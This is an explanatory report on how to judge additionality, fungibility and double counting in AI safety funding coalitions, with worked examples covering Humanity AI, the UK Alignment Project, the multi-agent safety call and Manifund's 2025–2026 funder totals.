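# Additionality and Fungibility of Money in AI Safety Funding Coalitions

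## What additionality and fungibility mean, and who funds AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, and philanthropic donors pay for a large share of it. Sometimes several donors form a coalition and announce a joint fund, whose total is called the headline figure. Some or all of that money may not be new. Additionality is the amount by which the fund's money exceeds the baseline, which is what the same funders and everyone else would have given if the coalition had not existed. Additionality is hard to observe because money is fungible, meaning that a gift for one purpose can free other money for a different one.

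Suppose three foundations, Alder, Birch and Cedar, announce a $30M joint fund for AI safety and put in $10M each. Alder moves its $10M from an AI safety programme it already runs. Birch adds $10M that it would not otherwise have given to the field. Cedar also adds $10M, but an outside donor who had planned to give $4M to AI safety reads the announcement, decides the field now has enough, and gives the $4M to a hospital.

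With the fund, AI safety receives $30M from these four parties. Without it, Alder's programme would have paid out its $10M and the outside donor would have given $4M, which makes $14M. The additionality ratio is the difference between the two totals, divided by the headline figure:

($30M − $14M) / $30M ≈ 0.53

So roughly 53 cents of each announced dollar are extra. Economists call the outside donor's reaction displacement, or crowding out. The displacement rate is the number of cents that other donors withdraw for each dollar a donor adds, which is 40 for Cedar's gift. If Cedar's gift had prompted the outside donor to give more, that would be crowding in. In this example, Alder's relabelled budget lowers the ratio more than the outside donor's withdrawal does. Nobody could learn the $14M figure from the announcement, because it describes a situation that did not occur.

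Government economists face the same problem when they judge a housing scheme or a jobs programme. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) gives the example of an area where employment rises from 8,000 to 20,000 jobs over ten years with a public scheme in place. Without the scheme, employment would have reached 15,000 anyway, so the scheme adds 5,000 jobs rather than the full increase of 12,000. If employment would otherwise have fallen to 5,000, the same scheme adds 15,000 jobs. Neither calculation uses the starting figure of 8,000. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the current guidance on appraising public spending, calls the comparison case "business as usual" and requires officials to keep it on every shortlist as a benchmark.

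This matters a lot in AI safety because the field is growing so fast. Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, committed $168M to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351M in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). When budgets double in a year, a coalition's total can far exceed its members' previous giving even if they would have given all of that money anyway.

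The ratio depends on the years one looks at. A fund that brings a 2028 grant forward to 2026 adds money in 2026 and takes the same amount away in 2028. The Homes and Communities Agency counts activity as additional if it happens earlier than it otherwise would. Dollars are also only a stand-in for what they buy. UKIB, the UK's state infrastructure bank, quotes a Treasury definition of additionality as "a real increase in social value" and treats financial additionality as one part of it.

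### Additional to what?

The ratio also depends on whether one measures it for a project, the AI safety field, or philanthropy as a whole. The same money can be fully additional to one of these and not additional at all to another.

Suppose a laboratory needs $4M for a set of safety tests and a donor called Birch pays all of it. If Birch hadn't paid, another donor, Elm, would have. The laboratory would have had the $4M anyway, so Birch's gift adds nothing to the project. The gift's effect elsewhere depends on what Elm does with the $4M it didn't spend and where Birch's $4M came from.

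| What happens | Added to the project | Added to AI safety | Added to philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm gives its $4M to another AI safety group | $0 | $4M | $4M |
| Elm gives its $4M to a hospital | $0 | $0 | $4M |
| Elm keeps its $4M | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Elm gives its $4M to another AI safety group, but Birch paid by cutting a climate grant | $0 | $4M | $0 |

If Elm stays in the field, Birch has in effect funded whatever Elm chooses next, and the field gains the full $4M. But a grantee or donor who looks only at the laboratory's accounts would conclude that the gift was wasted.

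The same applies to the $30M fund. Its ratio is 0.53 for AI safety and 0.67 for philanthropy, where the outside donor's $4M still reached a charity. The philanthropy figure holds only if Birch and Cedar used money they would not otherwise have given away. If both have fixed annual budgets and cut other grants to join, the fund adds nothing to philanthropy. The Homes and Communities Agency advises appraisers to define the target area before they measure anything. It expects displacement to rise as the area widens, because a wider area contains more of the activity that a scheme competes with. Birch's climate grant fits that pattern. Elm's second gift is an exception, because the missing $4M is counted when the area widens from the project to the field.

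### Fungibility inside a budget and between funders

A donor can give general support, which the grantee may spend as it likes, or restrict a gift to one programme. Restricting a gift often does not guarantee that the programme gets more money. GiveWell's *“Room for more funding” continued* (2009) explains why, using the example of Smile Train, a charity that pays for cleft surgery. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, believed that Smile Train had more money for surgery, its core programme, than suitable doctors to spend it on. Smile Train could assign a restricted gift to surgery and move the same amount of unrestricted money to research or information materials. Its accounts would show the gift paying for surgery, but the actual effect would be more research and more leaflets.

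By this reasoning, a restriction forces a charity to spend more on a programme only when the gift is larger than the unrestricted money already in it. If a charity spends $3M of unrestricted money on a programme, a restricted gift of $2M can leave the programme's budget unchanged, but a gift of $5M must raise it by at least $2M. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that charities do not reshuffle their money so perfectly. He guessed that perhaps half of them spend more on what donors earmark, though he had no firsthand knowledge of such cases. GiveWell thought that small gifts to large charities very rarely have this effect. Its evidence was a set of audited accounts in which most large charities held a sizeable amount of free unrestricted money. This shows that the charities could reshuffle their money, but not whether they did.

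Many AI safety grantees are small, and one grant can be most of a programme's budget, so restrictions probably change how money is spent more often there than at a large aid charity. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and also makes grants, is one exception. It received $25.6M in general support from Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and has raised $71M in all. If Coefficient had restricted its grant to courses, BlueDot could have shifted other donors' money towards making grants.

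Fungibility between funders means that a gift to a project frees up another donor's money. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* compares this to a wedding registry, where a guest who sees that someone else has bought the toaster will buy something different. But if half the cutlery is missing, guests may hurry to complete the set. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the two effects the names used in this literature, with "funging" for money that crowds out other sources and "leverage" for influence on how others spend. For the other donor, funging means reducing their own grant because someone else has given to the same project.

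GiveWell puts numbers on this for a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. In Sokoto State in Nigeria its researchers see a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay if GiveWell did not. In Togo they see a 65% chance. They do not treat the displaced money as lost, and value the Global Fund's alternative spending at about 14% of the programme's own value. A simple calculation with these figures goes as follows, where *p* is the chance that the other funder would have paid and *v* is the relative value of what it funds instead:

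share of the value that remains = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *v*

For Sokoto this gives 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.14, or about 83%, and for Togo 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14, or about 44%. GiveWell's full estimates differ more (around 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto, 11 times in Togo) because the two places differ in more than displacement. The probabilities are subjective guesses, as a GiveWell employee told a reader who asked where they came from.

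How like-minded the donors are affects *v*, the value of the displaced funder's next choice relative to the original programme. If that next choice were 90% as good, Togo's figure would rise from 44% to about 94%, and displacement would hardly matter. Whether displaced AI safety donors have a next choice that good is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by donor.

Money from one funder can also be a poor substitute for money from another. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that money is less fungible in policy work than in delivering services, because a group's funding sources affect its standing. A right-of-centre think tank benefits from identifiably right-of-centre funders, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones, in a way that a larger grant from another donor doesn't replace.

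### Forms of coalition

Funders can collaborate without pooling their money. Bridgespan's *Releasing the Potential of Philanthropic Collaborations* (2021), which surveys funder collaborations, uses "funds", "collaboratives" and "platforms" interchangeably but notes that not all of them are pooled funds. Stanford PACS's *Funding with Others* (2020) lists coordinating funding with other donors separately from pooling it. Four forms of collaboration are worth distinguishing when assessing additionality.

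In a **pooled fund**, several donors pay into one pot, and grants are made through a single decision process. According to Candid's *Types of Funder Collaboratives*, the fund spends the money without distinguishing it by donor. An AI safety example is Shared Horizons, the Astralis Foundation's main vehicle, which gathers money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. Once the money is in the pot, an observer can tell whether it was new only from the contributors' own budgets.

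In **aligned grantmaking**, each funder makes grants from its own budget but counts them towards a shared initiative. A grantmaker quoted in Candid's *Types of Advocacy Collaboratives* finds this easier than pooling because it needs less staff and less buy-in. That also makes it the form in which a funder can most easily relabel grants it had already planned, as Alder did.

**Co-funding a single project** means that two or more funders each make a separate grant to the same grantee. Candid describes how the seven foundations of the Partnership for Higher Education in Africa did this as part of a wider alignment of their strategies, with each member's grant counting toward an agreed sum. Displacement is most direct here because every donor can see how much of the agreed sum is still missing.

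In a **joint call for proposals**, several funders invite applications together under one set of terms. According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org jointly called for research on multi-agent AI safety in 2026, offering up to $10M in total. Such a figure is a maximum, so the funders may award less.

Real coalitions mix these forms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for instance, runs one evaluation process for two donors whose contributions remain separately visible.

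### Who funds AI safety

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, researches grants and recommends them to donors. Its main funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away across all causes (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

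The other funders are smaller, and Manifund, itself a platform for public grant proposals, profiles most of them:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019 for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026.
- Longview Philanthropy mainly advises large donors on where to give, and runs some funds of its own.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which the former investment manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023, spends several donors' money on time-sensitive gaps.
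- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants from 2017, many of them to individuals, until it closed in August 2026 and the Transformative AI Fund took its place.
- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays for academic research, some of it on AI safety.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is building a grant programme for what it calls AI resilience.
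- Government bodies take part as well. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund with public, philanthropic and corporate backers, and two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly fund university research on the control and robustness of AI.

Coefficient Giving is far larger than any of these funders. Manifund estimates that Coefficient gave $409M to AI safety in 2025, using a broader count than Coefficient's own, and that Longview, the next largest funder, gave $60M. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A 5% change in that budget would be more than $50M, compared with the $40M that Manifund expects AISTOF to give that year.

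The baseline for almost any coalition in the field therefore depends on what one organisation, Coefficient, would have done. If Coefficient would have funded a project anyway, a joint fund that pays for it adds nothing to the project and only frees Coefficient's money. A dominant donor may also discourage other donors. In *GiveWell*, a series of critical essays, Hoffman discusses the worry that other donors would abandon a programme in advance if they expected Good Ventures to fund every good opportunity in it. He accepts that the problem is real but does not think it is mainly about funding.

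A large funder's size can also make other donors' money more valuable. Coefficient Giving points out that many grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their income, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, wrote in a comment under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that money from other sources is scarcer than Coefficient's own. On this view, an outside dollar is worth more than a dollar to the field, although Coefficient was trying to recruit donors when it made the argument.

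In the same post, Muehlhauser writes that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. He was recruiting, so he had reason to stress the shortage, and one commenter replied that five named organisations could each absorb another $10M. But if Muehlhauser is right, Coefficient is short of staff time rather than money, and a coalition that takes over one of its grants saves it some of both. How soon the freed money returns to the field then depends less on Coefficient's budget than on whether a grantmaker has time to find another use for it.

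## What the announced total of a joint fund contains

The announced total can include cash in a shared account, grants that members make from their own budgets, government research money, donated computing time, investments in companies, and promises for later years. Some of these are much easier to relabel than others.

Pooled cash is new to AI safety if the contributors would otherwise have kept it or spent it on other causes. If a foundation contributes money from its existing AI safety programme, as Alder did, pooling only changes who chooses the grantees.

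An aligned grant is new if the funder would not have made it without the coalition. When a funder renews an earlier grant, only the increase can be new. Suppose Alder has been giving a think tank $600,000 a year and would have continued, but now gives it $1M under a coalition's name. The coalition's total rises by $1M, but the think tank's income rises by only $400,000.

Government money usually comes from a budget that a ministry or legislature has already set. It is new to AI safety if the budget grew because of the coalition, or if officials moved the money from another field. The Government of Canada (2025) pledged CA$1M to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and chose the research institute CIFAR to handle the money. But Canada's public register, *Grants and Contributions*, lists an AI safety contribution to CIFAR whose reference number dates from the last quarter of 2024,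 more than six months before the pledge. If the CA$1M came out of that contribution, which seems likely, Canada had set the money aside for AI safety before the coalition existed. Joining would then have influenced which projects got the money without increasing the total spent on AI safety.

Companies can contribute computing time instead of cash, and someone then has to estimate its value in money. According to Manifund, in October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Such a valuation could be based on the list price, the company's cost of providing the compute, or what the recipients would have paid for it.

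The list price of donated computing credits, the provider's cost of supplying them and their value to the recipient can differ widely. Suppose a university group receives credits with a list price of $1M, which cost the provider $400,000 to supply. The group had planned to buy $300,000 of computing from its grants. It can now spend that $300,000 on salaries, and it has another $700,000 of computing that it had not chosen to buy at list price. The credits are probably worth between $300,000 and $1M to the group, and a coalition that counts them at list price uses the top of that range. They could be worth more if the group had no way of buying the hardware. They are new funding only if the provider would not have given them to AI safety researchers anyway, for example through an existing academic programme.

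Some totals combine cash and services. The company Mercor has committed $5M to a safety fund that, according to Manifund, covers researchers' hours, the cost of running AI models and conference stipends, as well as the time of experts from Mercor's platform.

A venture investment, which buys shares in a company, is additional if neither this investor nor anyone else would otherwise have backed the company on similar terms. A start-up with good commercial prospects can usually find another investor, so the investments most likely to be additional are the ones that look least profitable. Investors, unlike donors, may also get their money back. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving by default donates its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation instead of keeping the returns, but most investors keep their stakes. A total that adds investments to grants therefore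 includes some money that investors may get back.

Multi-year pledges look large next to annual budgets. The tech investor Jan Beckers committed €50M to the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years, or about €7M to €17M a year. A multi-year pledge adds new money only to the extent that it exceeds what the funder would otherwise have given over the same years. In a growing field, that amount may be well above what the funder gives today.

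### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500M initiative. Its scope is wider than AI safety, as members fund work on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. The MacArthur Foundation, which leads the coalition with the Omidyar Network, said that members would begin aligned grantmaking that autumn, and that a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors would start making grants in 2026.

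Spread evenly, $500M over five years is $100M a year. The Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* mentions another coalition from the same year, in which the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools for public defenders, social workers and similar groups. That total is twice as large but averages about $67M a year.

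MacArthur described the $500M as "new investments". Foundations make new grants every year, so the phrase could cover grants that the members would have made without the coalition. MacArthur's launch announcement does not include how much the ten foundations already spent on AI, or how the $500M is split between members or between pooled and aligned money. As the Associated Press reports it, members must make grants in at least one of the five areas, which restricts the subject of the grants but not the amount. Mellon already funds the humanities and Lumina already funds education, so both could meet this requirement with grants fairly close to their usual work.

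MacArthur's own share gives a closer view. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10M of aligned grants, made up as follows:

- $2M each to the AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics
- $1M each to New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth
- $500,000 each to Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group

Some of this probably continues earlier support. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, told the Associated Press that the foundation was increasing its grant to the Pulitzer Center as part of the effort, so only the increase can be new. New America will use its $1M to start a series of international dialogues. That project may well be new, but MacArthur might otherwise have given the money to a different AI grantee.

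The pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026. The total in the headline of the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) combines $8M that the fund had awarded with $10M that it had set aside for an open call that summer, which had no recipients yet. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* divides the $8M into $500,000 for each of ten organisations and $3M for AI Civics, a programme that Data & Society leads with the Digital Public Library of America.

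The $18M is 3.6% of the $500M, and the $8M is 1.6%. Adding MacArthur's $10M to the $18M brings the identifiable money to about $28M, or 5.6%, about seven months into a five-year programme. The true figure must be higher, because other members make aligned grants too. The Associated Press names two grantees, the National Black Tech Ecosystem Association and a Howard University law initiative, that are on neither MacArthur's list nor the pooled fund's. The pooled money is the most likely to be new, and the Associated Press wrote that members would "pool new money". But it is a small part of the total so far, and most of the rest may be aligned grants.

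AI Now, the Pulitzer Center and Data & Society received grants both directly from MacArthur and from the pooled fund. The grants are separate, so this is not double counting, but MacArthur could later cut its own grants to these three if the pooled fund keeps supporting them.

Ten foundations made a similar announcement in 2023, when they said they were contributing more than $200M to AI in the public interest, in support of priorities that Vice President Kamala Harris had set out. The Ford Foundation's published list of the ten includes six members of Humanity AI.

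| Membership | Foundations |
|---|---|
| Both coalitions | Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard |
| 2023 initiative only | Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society, Wallace Global Fund |
| Humanity AI only | Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon, Siegel Family Endowment |

The overlap shows that these six were already funding work on AI, so all $500M could be new only if they kept up that earlier giving and added their Humanity AI money on top. It does not show that they relabelled existing money, because a foundation that raised its AI giving from $5M to $15M a year would also appear in both lists. A funder that is new to the list may also not be bringing new money. Siegel joined only in 2025, but according to the Associated Press it has long explored technology's effects on society.

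The 2023 total is a poor baseline for Humanity AI. Ford's announcement gives no period for the $200M, so we cannot convert it to an annual rate, and no amounts by member, so we cannot subtract the contributions of the four foundations that left. It also describes its examples as "ongoing work" that rests on years of investment. Some of the work counted in the $200M was therefore probably under way before 2023, which would make that total partly a relabelling too.

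### The Alignment Project

Britain's Alignment Project, which is closer to the centre of AI safety, funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend and on keeping them under human control. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project started in July 2025 with "over £15 million". The Canadian government's announcement from the same day gives the figure as £15.9 million.

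The project offers grants of up to £1M, up to £5M in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital for start-ups. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also contributes computing, but its post about the contribution, quoted in LatestLY (2025), does not give a monetary value.

It isn't clear whether the £15M includes the credits. Canada's announcement lists AWS among the members whose "investment" makes up the total, and AWS described its contribution as free computing credits, which suggests that the total includes them. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also says that an award may combine cash with compute credits, so a sum set aside for awards could include both. But the British press release lists grants, credits and venture capital as separate kinds of support, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment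 Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes £15M in funds for research proposals and, elsewhere, a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers".

If the £15M total includes the full £5M of AWS credits, the project started with about £10M in cash, minus the value of any Anthropic computing also counted in the total. If the total excludes the credits, the project started with £15M in cash, plus at least the computing that AWS actually supplied. The uncertainty is about a third of the announced total, and whether the cash was new is a separate question.

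Venture capital is more likely to be outside the announced total. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that private investors would take equity in return for their money and that it would announce the timing of their offers later, so the amount would have been hard to estimate at launch. This is still uncertain, because the institute names venture capital among the backers of what it calls a fund of over £27M.

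That larger figure dates from February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £12M of additional funding and six new partners: OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute, AISTOF, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. Adding the £12M to Canada's figure of £15.9M gives £27.9M, which fits the "over £27 million" in British statements.

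OpenAI gave £5.6M of the new money, which its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, states as $7.5M. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes the remaining sum, about £6.4M, only to "Microsoft and others". Microsoft sells cloud computing, so its share could also be credits. Renaissance Philanthropy, one of the six names, may add no money of its own. Business Today (2026) reports that it administers OpenAI's grant, which could be why it is listed as a backer.

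Canada's CA$1M is worth about £0.55M at the exchange rate its announcement implies. Together with OpenAI's £5.6M, that makes about £6.2M traceable to a particular funder, or 23% of the £27M. If the total includes the AWS credits and AWS supplies all of them, the traceable share rises to about 41%.

Relabelling is hardest to rule out for the public money in the remainder. The institute's guidance mentions two earlier grant schemes, the Systemic Safety programme and the Challenge Fund, so the institute had a budget for outside research before it launched the Alignment Project. The research agency ARIA, another backer, already had a £59M programme called Safeguarded AI, about four times the size of the new fund, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. An ARIA official said that partnerships through the Alignment Project would complement that programme. Charlotte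 Deane, who heads a participating British research council, spoke of "coordinating our efforts" and of a more coherent national system. Public bodies can coordinate usefully without adding any money.

The case for additionality is stronger for the £12M that came later. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At an average award of about £450,000, the original £15M would have paid for roughly 33. The new partners may therefore have let the project fund almost twice as many proposals, although part of their contribution may be computing. Whether the money was new to the field depends on what each partner would otherwise have done with it. AISTOF exists to fund AI safety, so its share would probably have gone to other AI safety work. OpenAI said that its grant complements its internal alignment research, and some of the $7.5M might otherwise have stayed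 inside the company. If so, that part was new money for independent researchers, even if OpenAI's total spending on alignment did not change.

The grants pass through more than one account. According to the application guidance, each funder in the coalition may score applications by its own criteria, and the institute's answers to applicants distinguish projects it funds directly from the others. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects belong to both the Alignment Project and CIFAR's own AI safety programme. The Alignment Project is therefore partly aligned grantmaking, although it presents one total.

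Official descriptions of the £27M have changed over time. In February 2026 the British government called it "available". In March, *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), described a consortium distributing "up to £27m". By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that the project had awarded over £27M to more than 60 projects in its first round. The government had promised a second round for that summer, but the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026 and expects to run other academic grants instead. Those grants may draw on the same budget. If they do, the funding would continue under another name, and counting only Alignment Project money would wrongly show a drop.

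### Promised, approved and paid

Money that has been awarded may not have been paid yet. The Alignment Project normally pays its grantees monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones. Most of its projects run for 6 to 24 months, so some of the money it awarded in February 2026 may not reach researchers until early 2028. Canada pledged CA$1M, but its four projects receive CA$165,000 each for one year, or CA$660,000 in total. The rest may depend on whether CIFAR extends the projects for a second year.

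The OpenAI Foundation's figures show how much announced, approved and paid amounts can differ. Manifund, citing the trade publication *Inside Philanthropy*, reports that by late September 2026 the foundation had announced commitments of $815M across all its programmes, approved more than $750M in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200M. It had approved about 92% of the announced money and paid about 25%. The foundation counts approved agreements, not cash paid, towards its goal of $1 billion in a year. Foundations commonly pay large grants in instalments, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the OpenAI Foundation will fail to pay. But an analyst who adds its approved grants to another funder's payments would overstate its contribution to current spending roughly fourfold.

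Only part of the $815M is for AI safety. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130M of grants for AI resilience, which includes model safety and defences against biological and cyber threats. By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants.

Some announced money is never given. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it would give $20M a year to AI safety. Manifund found that this seems not to have happened, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. Besides inflating one year's total, an unkept promise may lead other donors to hold back because they believe the field has the money. A later analyst may also include the $20M in a baseline and so underestimate what a new fund adds.

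The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, started in October 2023 as a "$10 million+" initiative and paid out most of its money in 2024 and 2025, or roughly $5M a year. It has announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. NVIDIA's $250M of computing would come to $50M a year if the company spread it evenly over five years. That is close to Longview's $60M for 2025, but researchers can spend Longview's money on anything they need, and NVIDIA's commitment is too recent for anyone to know how much of the computing they will use.

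Announcements can also be too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that its main round in 2026 would distribute $14M to $28M, but it recommended $63M. Public grant lists also have gaps. Coefficient Giving's database does not include a $160M grant to an organisation called Resolution that Coefficient announced in July 2026. When a pledged sum is missing from a funder's grant list, the funder may not have updated the list.

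## How the same money is counted more than once

Anyone who adds up several funders' totals may count some dollars more than once, even if every total is correct. Money often passes through two or three organisations before reaching a researcher, and each may report it.

### Four routes to a double count

A donor and the fund it pays into can both report the same gift. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed, it set aside about $0.9M for the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, which runs the new fund, describes the money as a seed grant of about $1M. Once the Transformative AI Fund grants the money to researchers, both funds can list it among their grants. One fund's total can also include another's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reported $21.29M for an earlier grant round, but this included $9.62M in grants recommended by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which SFF counted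 at Jaan Tallinn's request. Adding the two programmes' totals would have counted 45% of SFF's total twice.

An adviser and the donor it advises can also both report the same grant. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Dustin Moskovitz hired no foundation staff for Good Ventures and instead worked with GiveWell to create what became Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures pays for most of the grants that Coefficient recommends, so the two organisations' totals largely describe the same money. The overlap isn't complete, because Coefficient also advises other donors. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 and more than doubled the part that came from donors other than Good Ventures.

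An organisation that announces it "directed", "moved" or "mobilised" money may be describing someone else's money. Longview Philanthropy's total, for instance, is mostly its clients' money, and those clients may report the same grants as their own.

Every partner in a joint call for proposals can announce the whole sum. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org launched a call for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when many AI agents from different organisations interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call of up to $10M, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced a research fund, also of up to $10M, on the same day. The foundation's page *$10m Fund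 for Multi-Agent Safety* omits "up to". If all five partners recorded the full amount, their records would total $50M for a call that will award at most $10M.

None of these announcements gives each partner's share of the $10M. The application terms in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* refer to "the specific party or parties funding your project", which suggests that individual partners will pay for individual projects. If the partners publish who funds each project, an analyst can assign each grant to its funder. The partners had not announced any winners by 1 November.

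The call can also overlap with programmes the partners already run. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* presents the call as part of two existing research programmes. Google DeepMind writes that the call also advances ARIA's work on secure coordination between AI agents, which has a budget of nearly £50M, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. If ARIA pays its share of the call out of that budget, an analyst who adds the two budgets together counts ARIA's share twice.

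Finally, a funder can announce an old pledge again, as some foundations may have done in their joint initiatives of 2023 and 2025. An analyst can also count grants twice when combining sources. According to Manifund, Coefficient's public database lacks the $160M grant to Resolution and a grant of more than $70M to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. An analyst who adds both grants by hand now, and later adds an updated database that includes them, will count more than $230M twice.

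Grants can also be counted twice when a funder changes their recorded dates. Manifund found that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97M to $85M within two weeks, and suspects that Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. If any grants moved to 2026, someone who added the old 2025 figure to a new 2026 figure would count them in both years.

### Subtracting the transfers

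The way to avoid double counting is to count money only when it reaches a final recipient, meaning someone who spends it instead of granting it to others. This procedure, called netting, has three steps. One lists what each funder paid out in a given year, marks every payment from one listed funder to another, and subtracts those payments from the sum:

money reaching final recipients = sum of all outflows − transfers between listed funders

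Suppose Alder pays out $10M in a year, including $4M to a regranting fund, and the fund pays $6M to researchers. Their outflows add up to $16M. Subtracting the $4M transfer leaves $12M, which is what researchers received ($6M directly from Alder and $6M from the fund). Subtracting the transfer also works if the fund keeps Alder's $4M until the next year. The fund then pays out only $2M, so total outflows are $12M and researchers receive $8M.

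A list of grants should include either the adviser or its donor for each grant, not both. A joint funding call should appear either as its own row or as shares in the partners' rows. The list should record payments instead of announcements, so that repeated pledges aren't counted. If a grantee spends part of a grant on its own work and passes on the rest, only the part it passes on should be subtracted from the total.

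### Manifund's table of funders

Manifund's bulletin lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and what Manifund expects them to give in 2026. The table below totals the figures for each year. Earlier sections introduced most of these funders. Macroscopic is a Swiss grantmaker, and Lightcone Commons is a platform, launched in July 2026, through which several funders choose grants and share their cost.

The last column shows how much of each 2026 figure may also be counted in another row. Each transfer appears only in the row of the fund that receives it, so that it isn't subtracted twice.

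| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Possible overlap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | – |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | – |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | unknown |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | – |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | unknown |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | $0–29M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | $2–7.8M |
| AISTOF | $15M | $40M | – |
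| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | – |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | $0–11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10M | – |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | $2.8M |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | $1.2M | $4M | $0–0.9M |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | **$4.8–51.5M** |

The transfer from AISTOF to Manifund is the easiest to measure. AISTOF made 28 grants worth $2.77M through its Manifund account between January and 1 November 2026, and both organisations' totals include them.

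The LTFF's row seems to be based on the $3.7M the fund had left when it closed. About $2M of this, possibly as much as $2.8M, goes into the first round of Lightcone Commons. The remaining $0.9M is the seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund. The LTFF and the Transformative AI Fund share a row, so the seed grant needs to be subtracted only if the new fund doesn't pay it out this year.

BlueDot's row is harder to judge. Coefficient's 2025 grant to BlueDot covers three years. If Coefficient counted the whole grant in 2025, the awards BlueDot made from that grant in 2026 don't overlap with Coefficient's 2026 figure. But Coefficient may count yearly instalments, and in September 2026 it gave BlueDot another grant to take over Coefficient's career transition programme. In principle, all $11M of BlueDot's awards could come from Coefficient's 2026 money, but the true overlap is probably smaller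 because BlueDot has other donors.

The largest uncertainty is about Moskovitz, who is giving $29.03M through SFF's main round. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, also listed him for about $5M in that platform's first round. If Coefficient's $1 billion includes these gifts, the table counts about $34M twice. InfluenceWatch, an online encyclopedia of advocacy groups and their donors, reports that Good Ventures makes all its grants through its partnership with Coefficient, so if Moskovitz paid from Good Ventures, the gifts may well be in Coefficient's total. But both SFF and Lightcone Commons name Moskovitz himself as the funder, and a commenter on Habryka's announcement described his Lightcone gift as "different money" from Coefficient's grants. The gifts are probably separate, though the comment is weak evidence. Even if they are, they come from the same fortune, and Moskovitz might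 otherwise have given the money through Coefficient.

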